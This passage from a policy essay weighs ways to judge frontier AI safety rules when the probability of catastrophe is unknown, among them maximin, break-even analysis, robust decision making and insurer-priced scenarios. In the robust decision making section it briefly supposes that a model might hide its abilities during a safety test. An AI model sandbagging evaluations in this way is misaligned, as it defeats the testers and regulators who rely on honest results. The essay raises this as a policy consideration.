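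Multiplying rough estimates produces a very rough result. Suppose analysts put the first probability between 20% and 80%, and each of the others between 5% and 50%. The product could be anywhere from 0.05% to 20%. This bounded uncertainty leaves some room for maximin. A narrower range would give Tokson a better reason to worry about AI, or to stop worrying, but it would weaken the case for maximin because officials could calculate with the probabilities instead.

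Tokson concedes that a rule might still be unjustified if policymakers thought the uncertain benefits it blocked were likely to outweigh the uncertain harms. Making that judgment requires comparing costs and benefits. He also had a fairly modest bill in mind, California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers. He praised it as a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it 13 days later.

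John McGinnis, also a law professor, starts from AI's benefits. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that regulators can't tell which lines of research are dangerous and would therefore hold back useful ones. In his view, the risks are neither imminent nor probable, national rules might strengthen rogue states, and nobody could verify an international ban. He wants governments to subsidise safer kinds of AI instead.

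Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, answer McGinnis with Sunstein's earlier Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which says that precaution is legitimate when people face a potentially catastrophic risk to which they can't assign probabilities. They add that Sunstein asks only that precautions achieve a given level of safety at the lowest cost, not that their benefits be proven to exceed their costs. But in his 2024 essay Sunstein also wants regulators to ask how much they lose by being cautious, so he supports the case against McGinnis less strongly than Druzin and colleagues suggest.

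McGinnis's objections are strongest against a ban on research, which would require officials to guess which line of research will prove dangerous. Officials who test finished models don't have to make that guess. His claim that the risks were not imminent is also harder to defend now that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid. McGinnis mostly attacks rules that would hold back research, while Tokson mostly defends basic safety requirements, so they disagree less than they appear to.

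### Sunstein's objections and answers

One objection Sunstein considers is that maximin is trivial when Gardiner's conditions hold, since anyone would pay $1 to avoid a catastrophe of unknown probability. He largely agrees, but says real disputes are seldom so easy because precautions usually impose costs and risks of their own. To apply maximin in those disputes, its supporters would have to drop Gardiner's condition that the lost gains matter little, and Sunstein doubts that they should.

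A trivial principle can still be useful for judging cheap AI rules. A company that opposed an incident-reporting rule could count the rule's benefits as zero because they have no dollar figure. Gardiner's conditions explain why a small, certain cost does not automatically outweigh a benefit that nobody can price.

Economists raised a more serious objection to Rawls, that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second gamble, which hardly anyone would choose.

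In a regulatory example from Phillips-Robins, a new heart drug will most likely save thousands of lives over ten years, but experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major problem that would harm a large share of the millions who take it. Under maximin, the regulator would have to reject the drug.

Sunstein replies that these examples include probabilities, whereas the case for maximin assumes that nobody knows them. He admits that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If people know that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, it makes little sense to spend without limit to remove it. This admission matters for AI, but less than it would for a danger with such a low upper bound, because nobody has shown that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is below even 10%.

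The remaining objection, which Sunstein accepts, is that pure uncertainty is rare. Maximin may still be useful when it does occur, but rare cases are poor support for a bypass that would cover every rule on catastrophic AI risk.

Sunstein also offers an example in which maximin gives a bad answer when nobody knows how likely each outcome is. Compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, the government should ban it. Yet with only those two outcomes, a ban would be better on average only if the chance of the loss exceeded 99.5%. Sunstein says regulators might reasonably use maximax instead, choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

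He suggests a rough form of cost-benefit analysis that doesn't need probabilities. Regulators would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would give up to avoid it. They need some sense of the size of each outcome, and he thinks they usually have it. Incident reporting passes this test easily. The department's testing rule probably passes too, unless it delays something very valuable. A ban on training is much harder to judge, because both the danger and the lost gains could be enormous.

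Governments also have to pay for their precautions. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 20 potential catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. Any of these dangers would be expensive to eliminate. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for disasters that are very likely to happen.

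Sunstein is still fairly sympathetic to precaution. He writes that decision theory cannot specify the right judgement in the hardest cases. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some of those measures turn out to be excessive.

### The one percent doctrine

The most famous example of worst-case reasoning in national security comes from a briefing in November 2001. The CIA had learned that al-Qaida's leaders had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. In his book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney responded with a new standard: the government had to react to even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear bomb as if it were "a certainty".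 Suskind read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, including his statement that Cheney had separated analysis from action.

As a decision rule, the doctrine multiplies the weight of a 1% threat by a hundred. If an attack has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the government should ordinarily spend at most $10 billion to prevent it. An official who treated the attack as certain could justify spending $1 trillion. The doctrine only doubles the weight of a threat with a 50% chance, so it exaggerates unlikely threats far more than likely ones. Officials who followed it would have no reason to deal with a 90% threat before a 1% threat of the same size.

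Unlike maximin, the doctrine also requires a probability. Officials have to know whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%, and people are said to lack that kind of knowledge about AI. The median expert estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 1% under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress. Under the doctrine, the first estimate would justify almost any response, while the second might justify none.

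In a 2008 essay in the London Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes what can happen when officials stop asking how likely a threat is. US authorities suspected that al-Qaida was hiding coordinates in the pixels of digital pictures, and at times in 2003 they sent large numbers of soldiers to Grand Central Station. The suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded. Waldron also argues that this approach could justify torture, because an interrogator could treat the possibility that a prisoner knew about a bomb as a fact.

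Drawing on an earlier book by Sunstein, Waldron says the doctrine gives too little weight to the possible downsides of the response. The invasion of Iraq was supposed to remove the chance that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. He had none, and the war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. The war shows that trying to prevent one catastrophe can cause another, but it is an imperfect test of the doctrine. Waldron thinks that some officials had other motives and that few of those who sincerely believed in the weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%.

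The Bush administration did not follow the doctrine consistently either. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observed that the administration had obviously not treated every 1% threat as certain. Because no government could do so, officials who claim to follow such a rule still have to choose which threats to apply it to, and may choose for reasons they never state.

### Catastrophe on both sides

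Officials cannot use worst-case reasoning alone to decide whether to act when both acting and not acting could lead to disaster. Phillips-Robins gives AI as an example, since it might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. Missile defence is another, because it could make a nuclear war less deadly or help to start one.

In AI policy, the danger of restraint is usually that a rival state will develop the technology instead. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that if the United States gave up advanced AI, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. He thought a treaty would be impossible to verify because people could do AI research in a garage. Garage research is now a poor description of frontier AI, since only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, but it is still hard to check what another country's laboratories are doing.

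Suppose the government is deciding whether to ban domestic training of frontier models. An American company might lose control of a model if training continues, but a ban might let a rival state take the lead. If the rival could also lose control of its model, the worst outcome is extinction with or without a ban, and maximin gives no answer. If officials assume that the rival would keep control, the worst outcome of a ban is foreign domination, which most people would prefer to extinction, so maximin favours the ban. The recommendation depends on which outcomes officials list, however unlikely each one is, and anyone who dislikes it can try to change it by adding a worse disaster to the option it favours.

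The one percent doctrine, which treats a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty, can require contradictory actions. If an official sees a 1% chance that an American model escapes and a 1% chance that restraint gives a rival a decisive advantage, the doctrine requires the official both to stop development and to race ahead.

Officials have to ask how much a particular rule would increase the danger of losing the lead to foreign competitors. Incident reporting would hardly slow an American developer. The testing rule might delay a model by some weeks, which would matter only if the lead were very short. A long ban would probably end the lead. Townhall's *The Real AI Risk Isn't Regulation. It's Strategic Blindness* (2026), an opinion column that warns against weakening America's competitive edge, still calls scrutiny of the few frontier systems that could threaten national security "common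 sense".

Delay may be dangerous even without a rival. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* reports on a paper arguing that concern for humanity's long-term survival should usually lead people to speed up technological development. McGinnis made a narrower version of this point in 2010, suggesting that advanced AI could warn governments about dangers from other new technologies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race to superintelligence, argue that caution does not mean giving up its benefits. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls spending several years trying to build AI as fast as possible before realising that making it safe would take separate work. They say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds, but that people who rush will get "nothing, and worse than nothing". If they are right, a pause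 only postpones the gains, and even an expensive rule comes closer to meeting Gardiner's condition about those gains. But their argument depends on a claim about probability, that disaster is very likely if developers rush, and people who doubt it have no reason to treat the years of delay as a minor loss.

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay that LawAI announced in 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock start from the same dilemma, that too much regulation could forfeit AI's benefits and too little could be disastrous for public safety and national security. They favour measures that keep the government's options open. Incident reporting is a good example, because officials learn from it and can tighten or drop the rule later.

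### How defence analysts have handled uncertainty

Many defence analysts have compared different ways of achieving a military aim by their cost and performance, although supporters of a bypass tend to assume that security officials plan for the worst case. RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, pioneered such comparisons, known as systems analysis, and taught senior officers the method in short courses. One set of course materials, prepared for the Air Force, was about military planning in an uncertain world, and the instructors wanted their students to become more critical readers of such analyses.

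The RAND lecture notes *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* point out that "worst possible" is hard to define, because planners can nearly always imagine an enemy who is a little stronger or luckier. The lecturer wanted analysts to consider how a weapon system would perform in both likely and less likely events.

In the early 1960s the Pentagon's leaders adopted these methods. *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent) describes the "Whiz Kids" whom Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's office recruited from places like RAND to make decisions more rational. They had their own Office of Systems Analysis. *How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith 1971) gives a history of the planning and budgeting system that the department used to assess military needs and choose among alternatives. A planner who looks only at the worst case can't answer the question in that title, because another missile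 or division might always help.

Later analysts put more emphasis on scenarios. RAND's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* sets out a way to study a range of plausible scenarios. Davis (2012) reviews two decades of RAND's work, partly funded by the Pentagon, on uncertainty in national-security planning. Some of this work led to robust decision making, which looks for policies that perform tolerably across many possible futures.

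A defence analyst could apply the older cost-effectiveness approach to the AI testing rule without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. In the invented example, the compute threshold costs $20 million for each dangerous model that gets a full test. The capability threshold costs about $9 million if screening misses nothing and about $11 million if it misses a third. These figures help the analyst compare the value of the two versions, but to decide whether testing a dangerous model is worth $9 million, the analyst would still need some idea of how likely the model was to do harm.

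## Analysing a frontier AI rule without reliable probabilities

The Commerce Department can't calculate the AI testing rule's expected benefit without a reliable probability of catastrophe. It can still work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule, and compare policies in ways that depend less on that probability.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis works back from a rule's cost to the risk reduction that would justify it:

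required yearly reduction in the chance of catastrophe = yearly cost ÷ loss averted

At $13 million per statistical life, a catastrophe that killed one million Americans would be a $13 trillion loss. If the testing rule cost developers $1 billion a year, several times the cost in the invented example, it would have to lower the yearly chance of the catastrophe by about 1 in 13,000 to break even. If it also cost the public $50 billion a year in delayed benefits from AI, the total cost would be $51 billion and the required reduction about 1 in 255. At the $10 million per life used in the earlier examples, the required reductions would be 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 196.

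Delay makes up 98% of the larger cost, so an agency that estimated testing costs carefully but guessed at the delay would be guessing at nearly all of that cost. The department can also start with an assumed reduction in risk and calculate how much delay the rule could justify. If it thought the rule would lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, the rule would be worth $13 billion a year and could justify at most $12 billion in delay costs on top of the $1 billion for testing.

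No rule can remove more danger than exists, so the department also needs a rough idea of the danger without the rule.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe without the rule | Share of the danger a $1 billion rule must remove | Share a $51 billion rule must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | Impossible |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77% | Impossible |

Two officials who thought that testing would remove a tenth of the danger could both support the $1 billion rule, even if one put the chance at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 1,000. Neither could support the $51 billion rule.

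The $13 trillion figure may look inflated because it multiplies the value of a statistical life by a million, and economists derive that value from what people pay to avoid small risks. The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rough check. Gilson reports Jones's estimate that lockdowns and other health measures cost the United States around 4% of GDP at the height of the pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, equivalent to about a million people in the US population. The $51 billion rule would cost less than 0.2% of GDP. However, the COVID-19 measures responded to a pandemic that had already begun, and people may be less willing to pay for protection against a disaster that might never happen.

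RAND has applied similar reasoning to AI. Its topic page *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* lists an October 2025 report on what must be true for measures against AI risk to be worth their cost.

### Who could judge the risk reduction

Nobody can observe a fall of 1 in 13,000 in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, but the department can convert it into a chance per dangerous model, which specialists have some basis for estimating. In the invented example, the compute threshold subjects 10 dangerous models a year to a full test. If the test stops all 10, a rule costing $1 billion breaks even if each model would otherwise have had a 1 in 130,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. For a rule costing $51 billion, the break-even chance is 1 in 2,550 per model.

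A biologist who had seen what a model could do might have a view on whether its release was more dangerous than that. She would need to consider how many people wanted to make a weapon, how many of them lacked only the knowledge the model supplied, and how often such projects fail for other reasons. Her answer would still be a judgement, but other biologists could criticise it.

Developers know their models best, but they also have the most to gain from a low estimate of the danger. The government depends heavily on them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that efforts to detect a loss of control rely on developers' own evaluations, with limited independent validation.

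The obvious alternative is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main centre for tracking and evaluating advanced AI. According to IFP, a think tank, CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million and would need at least $84 million a year to do the AI readiness work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The $69 million difference is small compared with the cost of a $1 billion rule, and better evidence could keep the department from adopting a bad rule or rejecting a good one.

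But more money would not immediately produce agreement. Ziosi and colleagues list the severity and likelihood of harm among the open problems in managing frontier AI risk, and say scientists lack a stable consensus because the technology is changing so fast. The department could ask government testers, outside scientists and forecasters to judge separately whether the danger is above or below 1 in 130,000. If they all put it well above that figure, or all put it well below, their disagreement about the exact probability would not matter.

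### When a rule adds risks of its own

The break-even formula assumes the rule only reduces danger. A testing rule might also increase it by delaying a model that could help doctors contain a pandemic, or by creating a new place from which thieves could steal dangerous test results.

If the delay raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that killed a million Americans by 1 in 20,000, the expected harm would be $650 million a year. The $1 billion rule would then have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1 in 7,900 instead of 1 in 13,000. But the added pandemic risk is as hard to estimate as the reduction in AI risk, so the department could only say which combinations of the two would justify the rule. If the rule added as much danger as it removed, it would not be worth any cost.

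The protection may also be temporary. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after a developer has shown that an AI capability is possible. Better hardware and algorithms and the spread of knowledge make the capability cheaper to reproduce, so more people have a reason to acquire it. Controls can delay its spread but may not prevent it permanently. If a test keeps a dangerous model off the market for two years, until someone else builds its equivalent, the department should count only two years of benefit, plus the value of any preparations people make in that time.

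### Estimates of compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published an official cost estimate for a federal rule like the hypothetical one. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, collects official figures for three narrower rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the first under President Biden, and it would have required companies with very advanced models or computing clusters to report every quarter. The other two are additions to California's privacy law. One covers risk assessments for personal data, and the other gives consumers notice and a way to opt out when companies use automated systems for significant decisions.

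| Rule | Who would comply | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting on advanced AI | Up to 15 companies | 5,000 hours a year in total |
| California privacy risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 businesses | $207 million in the first year, then $31 million to $62 million a year |
| California automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 businesses | $835 million in the first year, then $125 million to $250 million a year |

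The California totals are large because the rules reach tens of thousands of ordinary businesses. Each risk assessment would cost only $6,768 in the first year, based on 120 hours of work. A frontier AI rule would cover a handful of companies that would each do far more work, so multiplying the California figures would be meaningless.

The reporting rule is closer to the hypothetical one. California's economists assumed that lawyers cost $100.61 an hour, so 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry about $500,000 a year. Trade groups objected that the official estimate was much too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. The higher figure comes to about $12 million a year for 15 companies. At that cost, a reporting rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of the million-death catastrophe by about 1 in 1.1 million.

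Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers. For the reporting rule, their first-year estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours per company, compared with an official average of 333. He suspects that agencies underestimate such costs, but the chatbots' estimates for this rule varied too much to support him. There is little reason to trust the official figures either. When GAO reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

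*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that compliance would cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model, because the rules would apply only to organisations with enormous computing resources. The prediction is plausible for paperwork and tests, but it includes no figure and leaves out what the public would lose from delays.

In comments to the White House's science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites a much larger estimate, of more than $1 trillion over ten years, for what inconsistent state privacy laws would cost companies. Because that estimate covers laws in many states and on a different subject, it can't stand in for the cost of a single federal rule on AI.

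### Weighting the best and worst cases

Maximin looks only at the worst outcome. Farber recommends a variant that also counts the best one. Officials choose a number between 0 and 1, called alpha, to express how pessimistic they want to be. They then score each option with a weighted average:

score = alpha × worst case + (1 − alpha) × best case

With an alpha of 1, this is ordinary maximin. With an alpha of 0, officials look only at the best case.

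A version of the testing rule could be so strict that it would remove both the $13 trillion worst case and a best-case gain of $5 trillion from AI. It would cost $51 billion whatever happens. Without the rule, the score in trillions of dollars is −13 × alpha + 5 × (1 − alpha), or 5 − 18 × alpha. With the rule, it is −0.051. The rule scores higher only when alpha is above about 0.28.

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the best case.

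| Best-case gain the rule would remove | Alpha above which the rule scores higher |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.004 |
| $1 trillion | 0.08 |
| $5 trillion | 0.28 |
| $13 trillion | 0.50 |
| $50 trillion | 0.79 |

If no gain is at stake, almost any degree of pessimism justifies the rule. The 0.004 matches the break-even figure of 1 in 255 because alpha now takes the place of a probability in the calculation. But alpha only measures attitude, and nobody can discover its true value by studying AI.

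Applying the same alpha to different decisions leads to awkward results. With no gain at stake, an official who used a seemingly moderate alpha of 0.3 would pay up to $3.9 trillion a year, more than a tenth of US GDP, to remove the worst case, however unlikely it was. She would then have to treat every other catastrophe she could imagine the same way.

The method works better if officials compare models of the danger instead of single outcomes. Farber illustrates this version with two models of the same decision, one with an expected harm of $1 billion and the other $10 billion, when nobody knows which is right. In a pessimistic model for the testing rule, the yearly chance of the million-death catastrophe might be 2%, and testing might prevent one in ten such catastrophes. The rule would then avert $26 billion a year in expected losses. In an optimistic model, there is no danger and the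 rule only imposes costs. A rule costing $1 billion a year scores higher than no rule if alpha is above about 0.04, but one costing $51 billion a year scores lower at any alpha.

Comparing models also counts a lower chance of catastrophe as a benefit of the rule, which strict maximin does not. But it reintroduces probabilities, and somebody has to decide that 2% is the most pessimistic figure worth considering.

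Farber reduces the method to three questions: what is the best case plausible enough to consider, what is the worst such case, and how optimistic or pessimistic should officials be in balancing the two? He wants elected or appointed officials to answer them because the answers are value judgements that technical analysis can hide. He also thinks the questions are simple enough for legislators, journalists and the public to follow.

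He is right that the department's economists shouldn't choose alpha on their own. But a Commerce Secretary who chose it after seeing that the threshold was 0.28 could pick 0.3 or 0.25, depending on what the White House wanted. OMB could prevent this by setting a range for all agencies in advance. The department would publish the threshold, and an official who departed from the range would have to explain why AI deserved more pessimism than, say, pandemics.

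Even with a fixed alpha, the method counts only the best and worst cases, so two rules that share them score the same even if one does far better in ordinary years. Farber describes a variant that adds the expected value of the better-understood middle outcomes, but analysts need to know more about those outcomes to use it. He also describes a model by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, in which officials weight each possible set of probabilities and then adjust for how much they dislike not knowing which set is right. He thinks this model suits cases where uncertainty is tightly bounded, and the uncertainty about AI catastrophe probably isn't.

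### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is RAND's method for finding policies that hold up across many futures. Analysts start with a set of candidate policies and use a computer model to estimate how each would perform under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. They then search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails, redesign the policies to deal with those failures, and run the model again.

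A very small version of the analysis for the testing rule needs only two uncertainties. The first is how many of the 12 dangerous models are above the compute threshold. At present 10 are, but better algorithms could let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, leaving only four above it. The second is whether the cheap screening test misses none of the dangerous models or half of them. The department wants at least eight of the 12 to get a full test under all four combinations of these outcomes.

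The analysts first consider the compute and capability thresholds, each of which fails in two of the four futures. The compute threshold fails when dangerous models become smaller, and the capability threshold fails when the screening test is poor. The analysts therefore combine the two in a rule that requires full tests for all large models and screening for small ones.

| Future | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Combined rule |
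|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly large, screening misses nothing | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Mostly large, screening misses half | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Mostly small, screening misses nothing | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Mostly small, screening misses half | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Yearly cost | $200 million | $80 million to $110 million | $235 million to $270 million |

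Without estimating how likely each future is, the department can show that the combined rule meets the target in all four. That rule is also the most expensive, and the department can't determine from this analysis whether the extra protection is worth the extra money. If the target had been six models, the capability threshold would have met it in all four futures for less than half the cost.

A complete analysis would include many more uncertainties, such as whether a model would hide its abilities during the full test. If it did, all three rules would fail, and the analysts would have to look for a different kind of policy, perhaps one that limited how many people could use a new model at first.

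In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) applied robust decision making to automation. He tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of possible futures, which differed in factors such as the speed of automation and productivity gains. All the best-performing packages strongly encouraged companies to improve processes they had already automated, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality.

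That study shows that the method is practical for AI policy, but catastrophe is harder to model. Economists can base a model of automation on a long record of growth and wages, while no such record connects safety tests with deaths prevented. Sytsma also measured robustness partly by how often a package achieved its goal across the scenarios. Counting successes this way treats every simulated future as equally likely, so an analyst can make a policy look more robust by simulating more of the futures in which it works.

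Outside criticism offers some protection against that. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert 2025) describes a wider family of such methods that combine several models with learning and public deliberation. An AI company might point to a future the department had omitted, or argue that eight models was the wrong target. Officials could run the same software in secret, but they would hear fewer of these objections.

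### Rules that officials can reverse

Circular A-4's advice to consider more research before irreversible investments reflects option value, the value of being able to change course after learning something.

ICLE uses option value to argue against early AI rules. It says that regulators who wait can see what goes wrong and write more precise rules. Its main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to give passengers written notice of the risks and obtain their consent. ICLE credits the law with helping to create an industry that now builds reusable rockets, and says that regulators have gained enough flight data to write better standards.

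The comparison with spaceflight is weakest for catastrophic risk. Space passengers had accepted the danger, and the aviation agency kept its power to protect everyone else. A serious spaceflight incident would have killed a few people and then triggered new rules, whereas the first serious incident with frontier AI might be the catastrophe.

Whether option value favours waiting or acting depends on where the information would come from. Suppose the testing rule costs $1 billion a year. If the danger is real, the rule prevents $13 billion a year in expected losses, and if it isn't, the rule prevents nothing. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, the choices compare as follows:

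- A rule that stays in force for all ten years pays for itself if the chance that the danger is real is above 7.7%.
- If one year of test results would reveal whether the danger is real, and the department would then repeal an unnecessary rule, the rule pays for itself above about 0.8%.
- If the department would learn the same thing in a year without the rule, it should act at once only if the chance is above 7.7%. Below that, waiting is better.

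ICLE's case is therefore strong if ordinary use of AI will reveal the danger safely, but weak if only testing will reveal it. The tests would probably show much about what models can do, but a year of testing would hardly settle whether a catastrophe was possible. The 0.8% figure is the most favourable to acting early.

Information can be very valuable when a system may pass a point of no return. Farber cites a paper's estimate that early information about climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of the world's yearly output.

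A rule meant to be reversible also has to be practical to repeal. An agency normally has to go through public comment again to repeal a rule, and companies that have paid to comply may want to keep it if it burdens new competitors. ICLE recommends regular reviews and sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless officials renew them. Both would suit the testing rule, regardless of who is right about waiting.

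Some measures cost so little that the department hardly needs the calculation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends requiring developers to register any system whose development passes a set level of cost or computing power. It concedes that cost and computing power are imperfect proxies for danger and that officials should adapt the criteria over time. But registration tells the government who is building the most advanced models, and if the rule is mistaken, the main harm is unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

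### Disaster scenarios that insurers price

US law already makes insurers estimate the losses from disasters that have never happened. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares the losses from a very large attack with private insurers. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and all but the smallest have had to take part since 2017. The exercise includes a detailed scenario. In the 2026 version, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia at roughly the same time as a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Insurers estimate the property damage, disability claims and other losses, and work out how much they and the government would each pay.

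Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar exercise for AI. They note that AI war games already exist but don't produce systematic estimates of losses. Insurers have the staff to make such estimates and routinely do so with their own money at stake. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, and by one estimate more than 700 companies took part in 2017. A comparable private exercise by the insurance market Lloyd's involved 57 underwriting firms in 2023.

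The terrorism exercise mainly estimates how much a disaster would cost and doesn't estimate how likely it is, which the department also needs to know. Under the fuller proposal in *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, underwriters would estimate both, and the agency running the exercise would then publish the results and write a new scenario. Multiplying the two estimates gives the disaster's expected loss. For example, a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 and a cost of $500 billion adds $100 million a year to the total.

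One of their scenarios has a terrorist use an AI model to design a nerve agent and leave traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride. The department could ask underwriters to price a scenario like this twice, with and without the testing rule. The difference between the two prices would be an estimate of the rule's effect, which surveys about the total danger from AI don't provide.

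Carpenter and colleagues prove that analysts who skip this exercise will underestimate the risk. If the analysts would have noticed only 40% of the dangers the scenarios reveal, they miss 60% of the expected loss. But the proof measures the analysts' error against the underwriters' estimates, which may also be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues admit that imagined disasters offer no "reality check", and their simple treatment of this problem assumes that the underwriters' mistakes average out to zero. Averaging across hundreds of insurers could cancel out independent mistakes, but not a mistake they all made, such as trusting the same optimistic claim about how well developers can control their models.

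The exercise may also become less reliable as the disasters get larger. The 2026 essay mentions a modelled attack on nuclear power plants with losses above $240 billion, less than a fiftieth of the $13 trillion catastrophe. It accepts that an AI disaster might be global and set off others, and that critics could fairly doubt whether the terrorism model would scale, but replies that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001. That is encouraging for large accidents and cyberattacks. It is much less encouraging for the loss of control over an AI system, which resembles nothing insurers already price, and insurers could not price a harm that no scenario writer had thought of.

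Some people want insurers to go further and regulate developers by charging careless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are, in the usual sense, too poor to pay for the harm they cause, and suggests that competition distorts their decisions more than limited funds do. But no developer could pay $13 trillion, so even a perfectly priced policy would cover only part of the harm from the worst disasters.

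### When the methods disagree

These methods can give the department opposite answers about the same rule. If the yearly chance of the million-death catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, eliminating that risk is worth $13 billion a year, and the $51 billion rule fails the break-even test. An official who used the simple form of alpha-maximin with an alpha of 0.3 would adopt the same rule, even with a $5 trillion gain at stake. The answers differ because only the break-even test uses the 1-in-1,000 estimate. Choosing between the methods means deciding how far to trust that estimate, which neither calculation can determine.

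Other choices are openly about values. A catastrophe that killed a million Americans might also kill 20 million people elsewhere. If the department gave those lives the same value, the loss would rise to $273 trillion, and the $51 billion rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 5,400 instead of 1 in 255. Under Circular A-4, agencies report foreign effects separately, so the department could publish both figures. Its political leaders would then have to decide how much weight to give the one that includes foreign deaths.

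## Security rules made with and without cost-benefit analysis

Premise 4 of the bypass argument is that national-security procedures supply worst-case reasoning, and premise 5 is that the public gains more than it loses by using them. Both are claims about how officials behave, and the record since September 11, 2001 contains much evidence about both.

### What homeland security spending had to prevent

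*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) estimates that extra domestic security cost Americans more than $1 trillion in the decade after the September 11 attacks, including the costs of airport delays and terrorism insurance. Its main calculation uses a narrower figure of $75 billion a year: $50 billion in added federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments.

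They then asked how much terrorism the new spending had to prevent to break even. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45% of the original risk. The new spending therefore saves an average of $45 million for each attack that would have done $100 million of damage. At that rate, $75 billion a year breaks even only if the country would have suffered 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day, without any of these protections.

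| Loss from one attack | Attacks that would otherwise have to succeed |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion (London bombings) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (September 11) | About 1 a year |
| $1 trillion (nuclear bomb in a port) | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion (nuclear bomb at Grand Central) | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the spending was excessive, but the last row shows how much that conclusion depends on the assumed likelihood of rare, extreme attacks. Someone can defend the whole $75 billion if she believes that terrorists would otherwise explode a nuclear bomb in Manhattan every 30 years and that the money cut that risk by 45%. Mueller and Stewart say, however, that most of the money went on much smaller threats, such as bombs set off by individual amateurs.

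The calculation counts an attack that the spending deterred the same as one that the police stopped, so it already allows for a reply that defenders of the spending could make, that nobody sees deterred attacks. Terrorists were unlikely to attempt more than four attacks a day even without the extra spending. International terrorism killed an average of 420 people a year worldwide between 1968 and 2006, and most of those years came before the spending increased. But nobody can know how dangerous al-Qaida would have become if the United States had done nothing new.

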